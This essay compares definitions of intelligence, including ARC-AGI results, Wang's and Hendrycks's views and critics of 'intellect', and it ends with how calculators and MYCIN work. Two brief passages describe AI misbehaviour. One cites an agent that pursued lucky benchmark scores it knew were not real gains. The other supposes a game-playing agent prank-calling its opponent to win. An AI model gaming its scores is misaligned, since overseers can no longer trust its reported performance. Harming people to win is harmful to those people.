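Suppose the solution *S* takes 1,000 bits. If getting from *T* to *S* takes 500 bits, GD is 0.5. If the initial system reduces the 1,000 bits to 800, P is 0.2. Experience, E, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. The full measure includes weights for different tasks and ways of training, but it is built on the ratio GD / (P + E). A learner that needs experience of 0.1 to solve this task scores 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67, and one that needs 0.6 scores 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 0.63. Both reach the same skill, but the first is more than twice as efficient.

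Chollet also argues that the shortest account of past data can be bad preparation for the future. Suppose a learner sees two labeled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). A very short rule labels a point "true" only if it is positive. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", this rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. The example shows that compression can discard information needed later. It doesn't show that storing everything is better, because if −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

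Chollet uses human intelligence as the standard but does not regard it as universal. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible methods. He thinks machines could exceed human intelligence by learning more efficiently or over a wider range of tasks.

A common reservation is that learning is only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Legg and Hutter raise the related question of whether a young child, who adapts quickly but makes reasoning errors an adult would avoid, is as intelligent as an adult. Chollet wants his definition to be useful for research and does not present it as the only correct one. Goldfeder and colleagues also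 aim for usefulness when they propose judging AI by how quickly it adapts.

#### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test his idea. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language and rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from early childhood, about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without stated rules or goals.

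According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special test setup.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its input, tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with a standard harness that lets it carry forward notes it selects. With a different harness, the same model scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026). NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing the model inside a larger agent system.

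Some of the harness additions that may seem to explain the model's success were very general. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and condense a long session so that it could continue. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Neither setting contains a hint about the puzzles. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly, so the low scores partly measured poor memory.

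In 2019 Chollet compared the deep-learning systems of the day to a table that copies the response to the most similar past situation. That comparison does not fit systems that can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. But a high score is only part of Chollet's ratio. The models have had an enormous amount of training before the test, and nobody knows how much of it is relevant to the puzzles. Cost also varies greatly, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that the efficiency of systems with similar accuracy differed by a factor of more than a thousand. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots the score against the cost per task.

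### Wang's definition: too little knowledge and too few resources

Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. The definition has four conditions: the system has finite time and memory, new tasks can arrive at any moment, it must handle them in real time, and it learns from its own experience.

A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it has a procedure that gives the best solution, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure. Wang regards problems that meet both conditions as ordinary computer science. Intelligence is for problems where the system lacks such a procedure or the resources to run it, and its solutions are usually good enough rather than the best. Wang says that when a conventional program can solve a problem, its solution is always better. This is a reason not to expect a machine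 to be as accurate as a calculator just because it is intelligent.

Wang also separates what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and counts only the second as intelligence. He therefore objects to fixed tests, since once the problems are known, someone can build a system that solves them and nothing else. He would measure how far and how fast a system's abilities change, which is close to Chollet's view.

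Legg and Hutter consider resource limits either unnecessary or wrong in a definition of intelligence. If every real system has limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

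Wang asks whether a system can cope when it lacks what it needs. He does not divide ability by resources, so the rat example, though a good objection to doing that, does not apply to his definition. He also expects that some problems will always exceed the available hardware, so a much more powerful computer could still qualify as intelligent. The definitions do conflict over AIXI, which has unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter consider it the most intelligent agent possible, while Wang does not consider it intelligent at all.

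*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) combines limited resources with pattern finding. It defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to acquire, compress and use structure that helps a system predict and control what matters to it. In a toy example, an agent observes one bit that determines the right action and one irrelevant bit. An agent that learns the rule stores one bit, and one that memorises all four combinations stores two. Both always act correctly in training. When Djordjevic added more irrelevant bits, the agent that learned the rule succeeded in every environment, while the one that memorised succeeded in 54% of them. This definition avoids the three-part definition's problem with useless patterns, but someone still has to specify what matters to the system, just as Legg and Hutter's definition needs a reward.

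### Hendrycks's checklist

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues take a more practical approach, defining AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of human intelligence tests. The list has ten parts, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

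GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Aguilera Briones (2026) describes this profile in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* as strong where knowledge is dense and deficient in basic cognitive machinery.

A checklist is easy to apply and shows where a system is weak, which a single score on a difficult exam would not. But its equal weights are a convention, and it is based on the assumption that the abilities that vary among people are the right ones to measure in machines. Legg and Hutter had already objected to using human tests on machines, because a machine might be a collection of programs for typical test questions and be useless at everything else. Chollet would leave out reading, writing and general knowledge because they are products of learning.

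Henry Molaison's case shows how much can remain when one item on the checklist is missing. After brain surgery in 1953, he could hardly form new lasting memories, but he could still hold a conversation and had an above-average IQ. He would have lost up to 10% on the checklist. The loss would matter more under Wang's definition, which gives much more importance to learning from experience.

### The four test cases compared

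The table applies each definition to the four cases from the beginning. The first row shows what happens if processing information is enough.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess engine | Person | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Processing, patterns and theories | No, people found the patterns | No, it forms no theories | Yes | Yes by an everyday standard, but uneven |
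| Legg and Hutter: goals across environments | Almost none | Very little | Much more, but nobody has measured it | Much more, but nobody has measured it |
| Chollet: efficient learning | None, it learns nothing | Little or none | Yes, people are the standard | Considerable, efficiency unclear |
| Wang: adaptation under scarcity | No | No, or only within chess | Yes | Partly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: human abilities | A few per cent at most | Close to 0% | Close to 100% for a well-educated adult | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |

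Every definition except bare information processing excludes the calculator and the chess engine, though for different reasons. For Legg and Hutter, a chess engine fails because it succeeds in only one environment. GreaterWrong's *General intelligence* gives a similar example, in which the Go program AlphaGo could consider only legal moves, whereas a general agent might realise that waking its opponent with a prank call the night before could improve its chances. For Chollet, Deep Blue fails because engineers supplied its skill. A modern engine that learns from millions of games does find patterns, but it needs a great deal of experience and cannot apply what it learns elsewhere.

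This agreement weakens the argument that general AI will be superior from the start, because narrow systems support the argument's third premise only under the loosest definition of intelligence.

The definitions differ most over language models, largely because they treat training differently. Legg and Hutter would count everything a model learned from its training data, because their definition doesn't depend on where an ability came from. Chollet would treat that knowledge as something the model brings to a new task and give credit for what it does beyond that. Wang would ask whether the model goes on learning. It's fair to say that current models partly do, though that answer could soon be out of date. Their parameters usually stay fixed after training, but they can learn within a session and keep notes, and the newest models improve substantially over repeated games.

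Aguilera Briones similarly tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a performance-based definition supported the claim. The psychometric approach and Chollet's did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI could replace workers. The ARC-AGI results of 2026 would make Chollet's approach harder to use against the claim, but Aguilera Briones is right that better systems alone won't end the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

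### Is intelligence one quantity?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single number, and the checklist gives a percentage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such numbers are artificial. They argue that if one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible model will give it a very different score. Legg and Hutter's formula is a precise example of this, because an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine.

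Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of people. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. They trace AI's surprising errors to this difference. An image classifier that recognises objects reliably under most conditions may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. This error would suggest a serious impairment in a person, but the classifier may only be responding to features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

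The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions.

That conclusion doesn't follow. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It website, accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity but points to the gap between people and chimpanzees. People have gone to the moon, even though there is no exact scale on which they are better than chimpanzees. AI could similarly have limitations and still be far ahead of people.

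Both sides can be right. Suppose one system scores 9 and 8 on two abilities and another scores 3 and 4. The first is ahead whatever positive weights we choose. If the scores are instead 9 and 2 against 4 and 8, the second is ahead with equal weights, but the first is ahead if the first ability counts double. So only some pairs can be ranked without a precise scale. Even a chimpanzee, like Kelly's squirrel, may be better than people at something, so a clear overall gap means a lead under every reasonable weighting, not every conceivable one.

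How likely such a gap is depends on how much different tasks have in common. GreaterWrong contrasts two extremes. Someone who can drive a blue car can also drive a red one, but a program that plays noughts and crosses is no closer to recognising cats. People are better than chimpanzees at building ships, forging metal and proving theorems, although evolution prepared them for none of these, so the tasks must share some of the underlying mental work. If AI systems do that shared work well, they should improve at many tasks together.

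Inferring a common factor in machines from human test scores is less safe. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, *g*. Chollet observes that results in running, swimming and throwing would probably also be correlated, which would give a general factor of physical fitness. But a very fit person would still be helpless on the surface of Venus, so a factor that describes differences among people may not describe how people differ from machines.

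Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from that of AI. That prediction could be wrong even if they are right to reject a single scale of intelligence. Language models are now far ahead of most people in some domains, but AI systems still struggle with tasks requiring manual dexterity that most people find easy. How AI ranks overall against people therefore depends on how much weight each ability gets. If AI systems caught up where they are weak, the choice of weights would matter much less.

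## Intelligence and intellect

Some critics accept that computers can process information, find patterns and even form theories, but deny that this makes them intelligent. They think these three abilities define only the intellect, a powerful tool that needs something else to direct it. This objection is hard to assess because writers have used "intellect" and "intelligence" in opposite ways.

### Four uses of two words

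The Indian spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti makes the charge most directly in *Thought and the Awakening of Intelligence*, a conversation with the physicist David Bohm. Krishnamurti calls thought mechanical and measurable, and says that intelligence is neither. He uses "intellect" as another word for thought. Bohm compares thought to the information in a book, and intelligence to reading the book and seeing what it means. Krishnamurti gives nationalism as an example. People thought it up to make themselves secure, and it takes intelligence, in his sense, to see that it leads to division and war.

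The historian Richard Hofstadter used the words almost the other way round in *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life* (1963). History Unfolding's *The Return of Anti-Intelletualism in American Life* (2018) quotes his description of intellect as the "critical, creative and contemplative side of mind". For Hofstadter, intelligence is the practical ability to grasp a situation and adjust to it. An adviser uses intelligence to find the cheapest legal way for a client to pay tax, and would use intellect to ask whether the tax is fair.

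Jacques Barzun, another historian, treated intelligence as a private ability and intellect as a public stock. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Intellectuals* quotes his definition of intellect as "intelligence stored up" in shared habits, symbols and chains of reasoning. The alphabet took many acts of intelligence to invent but takes little to learn, and Barzun notes that millions of intelligent people, including Charlemagne, never learned it.

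The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, explains Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century distinction between *intellectus* (intellect), the direct, inward grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the process of reasoning towards one. Someone who sees at once that a whole is greater than its part uses *intellectus*, and someone who works through a long proof uses *ratio*. Aquinas regarded them as two ways in which the same intelligence works.

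| Writer | "Intellect" | "Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurti | Mechanical thought, based on memory | Seeing what thought means, or that it is false |
| Hofstadter | The critical side of the mind, which questions ends | The practical side, which works towards given ends |
| Barzun | Knowledge and methods that people store and share | An individual's own ability |
| Aquinas | The immediate grasp of truth | The whole power, including step-by-step reasoning |

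"Only intellect" is a serious complaint from Krishnamurti but would be close to praise from Hofstadter, who counts theorising as work of the intellect. In Barzun's sense of the word, the charge fits language models better than it fits the definition, because developers train them on text in which other people have stored their intelligence.

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is only about words by having both sides stop using the disputed word and seeing whether they still disagree. Restated without "intellect" and "intelligence", the critics' objection becomes up to five separate claims about what machines lack: judgement about which goals matter; insight that does not come by steps; understanding of meaning; feeling and a body; and consciousness.

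### Judgement about which ends matter

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the distinction in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Reckoning is the "calculative prowess" that lets AI win gold medals in mathematics competitions, write computer code and converse fluently. Judgement is "a form of dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

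Smith thought that judgement depends on a relation to the world that computers do not have. An intelligent being has to make sense of the world as a world of objects, which he considered an achievement of intelligence rather than its starting point. Mitchell adds that language models receive the results of this work "on a silver platter", in text that people wrote. Smith also required a system to distinguish appearance from reality and to care about the difference. He thought that computers "don't give a damn" about anything.

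Part of this claim can be tested. A system that cares about the truth should check its work when nobody is looking and report results that make it look bad. The agent in Epoch AI's experiment that pursued lucky scores did poorly by this standard, because it could tell them from real gains. If a system gave up reward to keep its results honest in situations unlike its training, that would be evidence that it cares about the truth.

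Smith could still ask whether anything was at stake for the system itself. Mitchell thinks not, because chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self that could have a stake in anything. She presents this as her own view, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle it.

People often lack judgement too. A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay complained that AI generates references to court cases that do not exist and that attorneys don't bother to check them. Both the software and the attorneys lacked judgement. Smith called judgement a standard to which human thinking should aspire. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's conception highly idealised and doubts that it gives clear guidance on when to use AI. The objection is fair, because an agency choosing between a machine and an overworked official needs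 to know which makes fewer bad decisions, and it cannot learn that from an ideal that neither meets.

Mitchell also endorses Smith's statement that no approach to AI has even begun to wrestle with judgement. This is too strong, because developers now work on alignment, which means trying to make models act in accordance with human values, and the results can be impressive. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from the model GPT-4o slightly higher than that of a New York Times ethics columnist. Such ratings are evidence that a model can give good advice, but not that it would follow the advice itself.

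#### Stanovich on intelligence and rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes intelligence from rationality, which he defines as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. He argues that IQ tests do not directly measure rationality, and he coined the word "dysrationalia" for irrational thinking in people with adequate intelligence.

In one of his experiments with Richard West, published in 2008, American students read that a car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with higher scores on the SAT, a university admissions test that correlates strongly with IQ, were no less biased. In general, the more intelligent participants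 did better mainly when something in the question alerted them to the possible bias.

The separation is less clear when researchers combine measures of many kinds of bias and reasoning error. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a long test of rational thinking, and its total score had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability. Cognitive ability accounts for about half of the variation in those scores. More intelligent people tend to be more rational, although a person can be intelligent and irrational.

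Researchers can give a language model the two versions of the car question in separate sessions. If the model has no stored memory, seeing one version cannot affect its answer to the other. They need new questions, though, because the published ones are probably in the training data. Even a perfect score would not address Hofstadter's concern, because someone can pursue a worthless goal without any error of reasoning. Stanovich does discuss whether people's goals are worth having, but nobody has an agreed set of correct answers to that question.

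### Insight that does not come by steps

In *Intelligence, Computers and the Mechanical Mind*, a 1980 seminar, Krishnamurti predicted that the computer "will be able to think much better, quicker", but he denied that thinking could ever produce intelligence. He argued that thinking depends on knowledge, which is always limited, whereas intelligence works through insight, the immediate perception of something as a whole.

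Thinking can reach something new even though knowledge is limited. A few axioms can yield endless theorems, and in October 2026 an AI model found a previously unknown algorithm for 3-SAT. Krishnamurti would probably have considered the algorithm a product of thought too, since he said the same of the atomic bomb.

Insight, as psychologists use the word, can be studied. In a 1987 experiment, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. With algebra problems, the ratings rose steadily. With insight problems, where the solver has to see the problem in a new way, the ratings stayed low until shortly before the answer came. The chessboard with two missing corners is one such problem. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in a machine by tracking how it represents a problem internally. A sudden reorganisation followed by a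 quick solution would be evidence for insight, while a gradual elimination of options would be evidence against it.

Whether there are steps also depends on how closely one looks. People can recognise their mothers in a tenth of a second without being aware of any steps, although the brain does a great deal of work in that time. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon thought everything of interest in cognition takes longer than this, while the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (not the historian) thought it happens faster. A language model can likewise perform billions of arithmetic operations and give a correct answer without writing out any reasoning. The distinction between *ratio* and *intellectus* therefore does not match the distinction between machines and people.

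Krishnamurti held that insight, in his sense of the word, has nothing to do with time and that thought cannot investigate it. If so, no experiment could detect it, and nothing could show that a machine lacks it or that a particular person has it. His claim therefore gives us no reason to expect machines to fail at any task.

### Understanding, and the dispute between Chen and Feser

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, with humans as the standard for "enough". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them.

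Erika Johnson, who reported on the argument for the University of California, writes that Chen and his co-authors do not require a general intelligence to be perfect, master every task, work as a human brain does or surpass people. Models sometimes present false information, but people have false memories. No person can control eight arms independently, as an octopus does, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Chen and his co-authors also treat speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of it. So even if they are right, a general AI would not necessarily have the strengths of a calculator.

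They consider three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

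They thought the leading models had reached the expert level. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that year is a good candidate for a result at the superhuman level.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects both the definition and the conclusion. He considers it circular to define intelligence by "cognitive" tasks if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite. He argues that mathematics, language and science are only consequences of intelligence, and that its essence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

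The charge of circularity does little damage, because Chen and his co-authors list the domains they have in mind. The comparison with pyrite is better, but it creates a problem for Feser. A miner can tell pyrite from gold because pyrite is brittle and gold is almost four times as dense. Feser's definition ought to provide a similar test that machines fail. Yet when a model finds a new proof and a computer confirms every step, the model appears to have reasoned from one proposition to another.

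Feser answers that it only appears so. However convincing a stage magician's tricks become, we know they are not magic, because they rely on sleight of hand and illusion. He believes the same is true of AI, because its algorithms respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He takes this distinction from the philosopher John Searle, who described a man alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The man's written answers convince Chinese speakers outside, but he understands no Chinese.

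A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole might understand Chinese even if he does not. Brain cells also respond only to physical and chemical signals, and no single cell understands anything. One of Feser's readers pointed out that people are not telepathic, so they must learn what words mean from sounds, gestures and other physical events. If that is enough for a child, Feser needs a further reason why it could never be enough for a machine. His reason is his belief that the human intellect is not wholly physical, so the dispute is at least as much about human nature as about computers.

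The comparison with magic also depends on our knowing how the trick works. Developers know how they train a model and which basic operations it performs, but Bergen says nobody has a detailed account of how its abilities arose. Some simulations are also more than imitations. Simulating addition gives a real sum, even though simulating a storm makes nothing wet. If reasoning is like addition, a machine that simulates it perfectly is reasoning.

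Researchers can test understanding in part, because someone who understands an idea can use it in new combinations, explain it, connect it to things they see, and notice where it applies. Three language models from 2025 failed to recognise the force of gravity in a list of numbers, which was evidence that they lacked understanding. Success on many such tasks would be evidence that a model had it. Feser says that mistakes reveal a program's lack of understanding, but that correcting them produces only "a more convincing simulation". This treats the evidence unevenly, since failure should count against understanding only if success can count in its favour.

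Several readers asked Feser whether he thinks there is anything computers will never be able to do. Another reader answered that his argument is about the nature of thinking, however impressive computers' performance may be. On this reading, the argument makes no prediction about what AI will achieve, so neither the olympiad medals nor the new proofs can refute it.

### Feeling and embodiment

The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* objects to using "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines. It describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person that develops through bodily experience, emotions and relationships. Its examples of what people can learn from include an illness, a reconciliation and a sunset. AI researchers understand a machine's intelligence functionally, as the ability to produce appropriate responses. The note therefore describes AI as a product of human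 intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and "do not know from within" what love or work means. He concludes that they do not understand what they produce. But he warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that the internal processes of current systems remain largely unknown. His conclusion must therefore rest on his view that feeling and relationships are part of what understanding is, rather than on an examination of those processes.

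The two documents use "intelligence" somewhat differently. *Antiqua et Nova* includes feeling and moral sense in the term. Leo XIV at one point treats intelligence as one faculty among several, and warns that it can overshadow affection, the will and relationships if people make it the measure of everything. His warning resembles Krishnamurti's complaint about the intellect.

It is easier to check whether an AI has a body than to determine whether intelligence requires one. Chen and his co-authors mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move and communicated through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking was healthy until he was about twenty-one, and he could still see, hear and feel after he became ill. His case shows that someone can remain intelligent without being able to move, but not that anyone could become intelligent without bodily experience. People blind from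 birth are a more useful comparison. They learn a great deal about colours from what others say, which suggests that language can supply much of the knowledge without the experience. A direct test would give new physical problems to models trained only on text and to models that had also controlled robots, then compare their performance.

Some evidence suggests that people need feeling to choose well. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient called Elliot, who had surgery for a brain tumour that damaged his frontal lobes. Elliot's IQ remained high, but he felt little emotion, could not settle simple decisions, and lost his job and savings. Damasio concluded that emotions help people discard bad options quickly. Other researchers dispute the details, and a machine might rank its options without emotions. If machines without feelings kept making mistakes like Elliot's even as their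 reasoning improved, that would support the view that choosing well requires feeling.

### Consciousness and full-spectrum superintelligence

The philosopher David Pearce includes consciousness in his conception of intelligence. The website Qualia Computing reproduces an extract from *The Biointelligence Explosion* in which he lists what "full-spectrum superintelligence" would need:

- binding, which joins many separate processes into one unified experience of the world
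- a self, so that there is someone to be intelligent
- the ability to work out what others believe, hope and intend
- a way to distinguish the important from the trivial
- the ability to explore and reason about different states of consciousness, such as dreams
- the rule-following, mathematical and linguistic ability that IQ tests measure

Pearce thinks that faster computers clearly speed up progress only in the last of these six, and that their effect on the others is less certain. If he is right, the argument that general AI is superior because calculators are fast applies to only one of the six.

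Some of the other items have proved achievable. To test the ability to read minds, psychologists use stories in which a character has a false belief, for example about what is in a closed box. In a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had earlier shown that small changes, such as making the box transparent, could mislead an older model. Varying the tests in this way can show whether the ability is robust. Researchers can also test whether a system picks out what matters, if they first agree on what that is.

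Binding has a practical side and an experienced side. People with a rare kind of brain damage cannot see motion, so a car that was far away suddenly seems close. A driving system that tracked cars smoothly would have solved the practical problem, but we still would not know whether it experienced anything. A reply on Qualia Computing asserts that artificial neural networks can never solve the binding problem, but we could not confirm or refute this from a network's performance.

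Asking a language model whether it is conscious doesn't help much, because its training data are full of people describing their experiences. Researchers can instead check whether a system has the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a central process that shares information with all the others. But the theories disagree, which weakens this evidence. It is also unclear whether intelligence needs consciousness. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see, so some useful processing happens without awareness.

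### Words, facts and values

Krishnamurti and Hofstadter both think that a clever person can fail to question what the cleverness is for, but they give opposite names to what that person lacks. Their disagreement is about words, and so is much of the disagreement between the Vatican and Chen's group. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill, and Chen and his co-authors do not claim that language models have bodies.

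The disagreements about judgement are largely factual. *Antiqua et Nova* states that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether a later system could. Tests can show how well a machine chooses between conflicting aims, whether it stays honest when dishonesty would be rewarded, and whether either ability improves as its reasoning does. The disagreements about meaning and consciousness are probably factual too, but the two sides have not agreed on an observation that would settle them.

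The dispute is also about values. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that equating human intelligence with AI could lead society to value people for the work they can do. It argues that a person's dignity does not depend on skills or achievements, and that an unconscious person has as much of it as anyone else. If so, protecting human dignity does not require denying that machines are intelligent.

Shannon Vallor, another philosopher whom Mitchell quotes, asks how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". As one of Feser's readers observed, though, machines that could do any human job would have enormous consequences whether or not we called them intelligent. For the argument about general AI, the critics' distinction matters most where a lack of judgement would change what a machine does. For example, a company might ask a machine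 for the most profitable price for a medicine and get an excellent answer, whereas a person with judgement would have asked who could no longer afford it.

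## Why narrow systems are fast and accurate

A machine can excel at finding the most profitable price for a medicine because someone has already decided what it should maximise. Calculators, expert systems and chess engines also solve problems that people have defined for them. This is one reason they can outperform people, though there are others, and the reasons differ from system to system.

### How a calculator adds

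A calculator adds numbers with a fixed circuit. In the simplest design, it stores them in binary, so that 6 is 0110 and 7 is 0111. The circuit has a small unit called a full adder for each column. Each full adder receives three bits, one from each number and one carried from the column to its right, and its wiring follows two rules:

- The sum bit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1.
- The carry bit is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

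For 6 + 7, the columns from right to left give:

1. 0 + 1 = 1, with nothing to carry.
2. 1 + 1 = 0, carry 1.
3. 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, carry 1.
4. 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

The result is 1101, or 13. Many pocket calculators store each decimal digit separately, which takes a more complicated circuit, but they also add column by column.

The method gives the right answer for every pair of numbers that fits in the circuit. The hardware also carries it out reliably, because it uses a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. If a voltage is slightly off, the next component still reads it correctly and passes on a clean signal, so small disturbances don't build up. A person adding a long column, by contrast, may forget a carry or lose their place. The hardware is also fast, and a modern processor adds two 64-bit numbers in less than a billionth of a second.

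This accuracy has limits even in arithmetic. A calculator with room for eight digits stores one third as 0.3333333, and some simple models show 0.9999999 when the user multiplies that by 3.

### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

Nobody has a method like this for diagnosing infections. MYCIN's programmers at Stanford relied instead on specialists' rules, and had collected about 500 of them by 1978. van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives this example:

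- **If** the organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen,
- **then** there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means that it started from a question and looked for rules that could answer it. If a rule depended on an unknown fact, the program tried to establish that fact from other rules, and asked the doctor if they failed. A doctor who wondered about a question could type "WHY" to see the chain behind it. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. The chain was as follows:

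1. The program had to find out which organisms needed treatment.
2. An organism needed treatment if it was causing significant disease.
3. An organism found in blood, which is normally sterile, was probably causing significant disease unless it had contaminated the sample.
4. Added penicillinase was weak evidence (0.4) of contamination.

MYCIN often had to draw one conclusion from several uncertain facts. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a rule that an organism probably belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, the family that includes *E. coli*, if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows with oxygen. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8. If the three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN takes the lowest, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's factor of 0.8 to get a certainty of 0.48 for the conclusion.

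Now suppose that a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4. MYCIN combines two positive certainties X and Y as

X + Y(1 − X)

which gives 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.688. The second rule closes 40% of the gap that the first left between its conclusion and complete certainty.

The programmers chose these formulas because they worked. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one contrary finding could cancel all the supporting evidence. In about 1977 the programmers changed the formula, and the same evidence then gave about 0.99.

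Unlike a calculator, MYCIN did not need precise arithmetic to be accurate. In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper ran ten cases after rounding the certainty factors in all its rules. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, MYCIN recommended the same treatment in every case. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the treatment changed in three cases. Rounding had little effect partly because a single drug often works against many organisms.

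### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's accuracy with that of doctors in a blinded study. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs based on the same written summaries. The doctors and the student could consult any book and had no time limit. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

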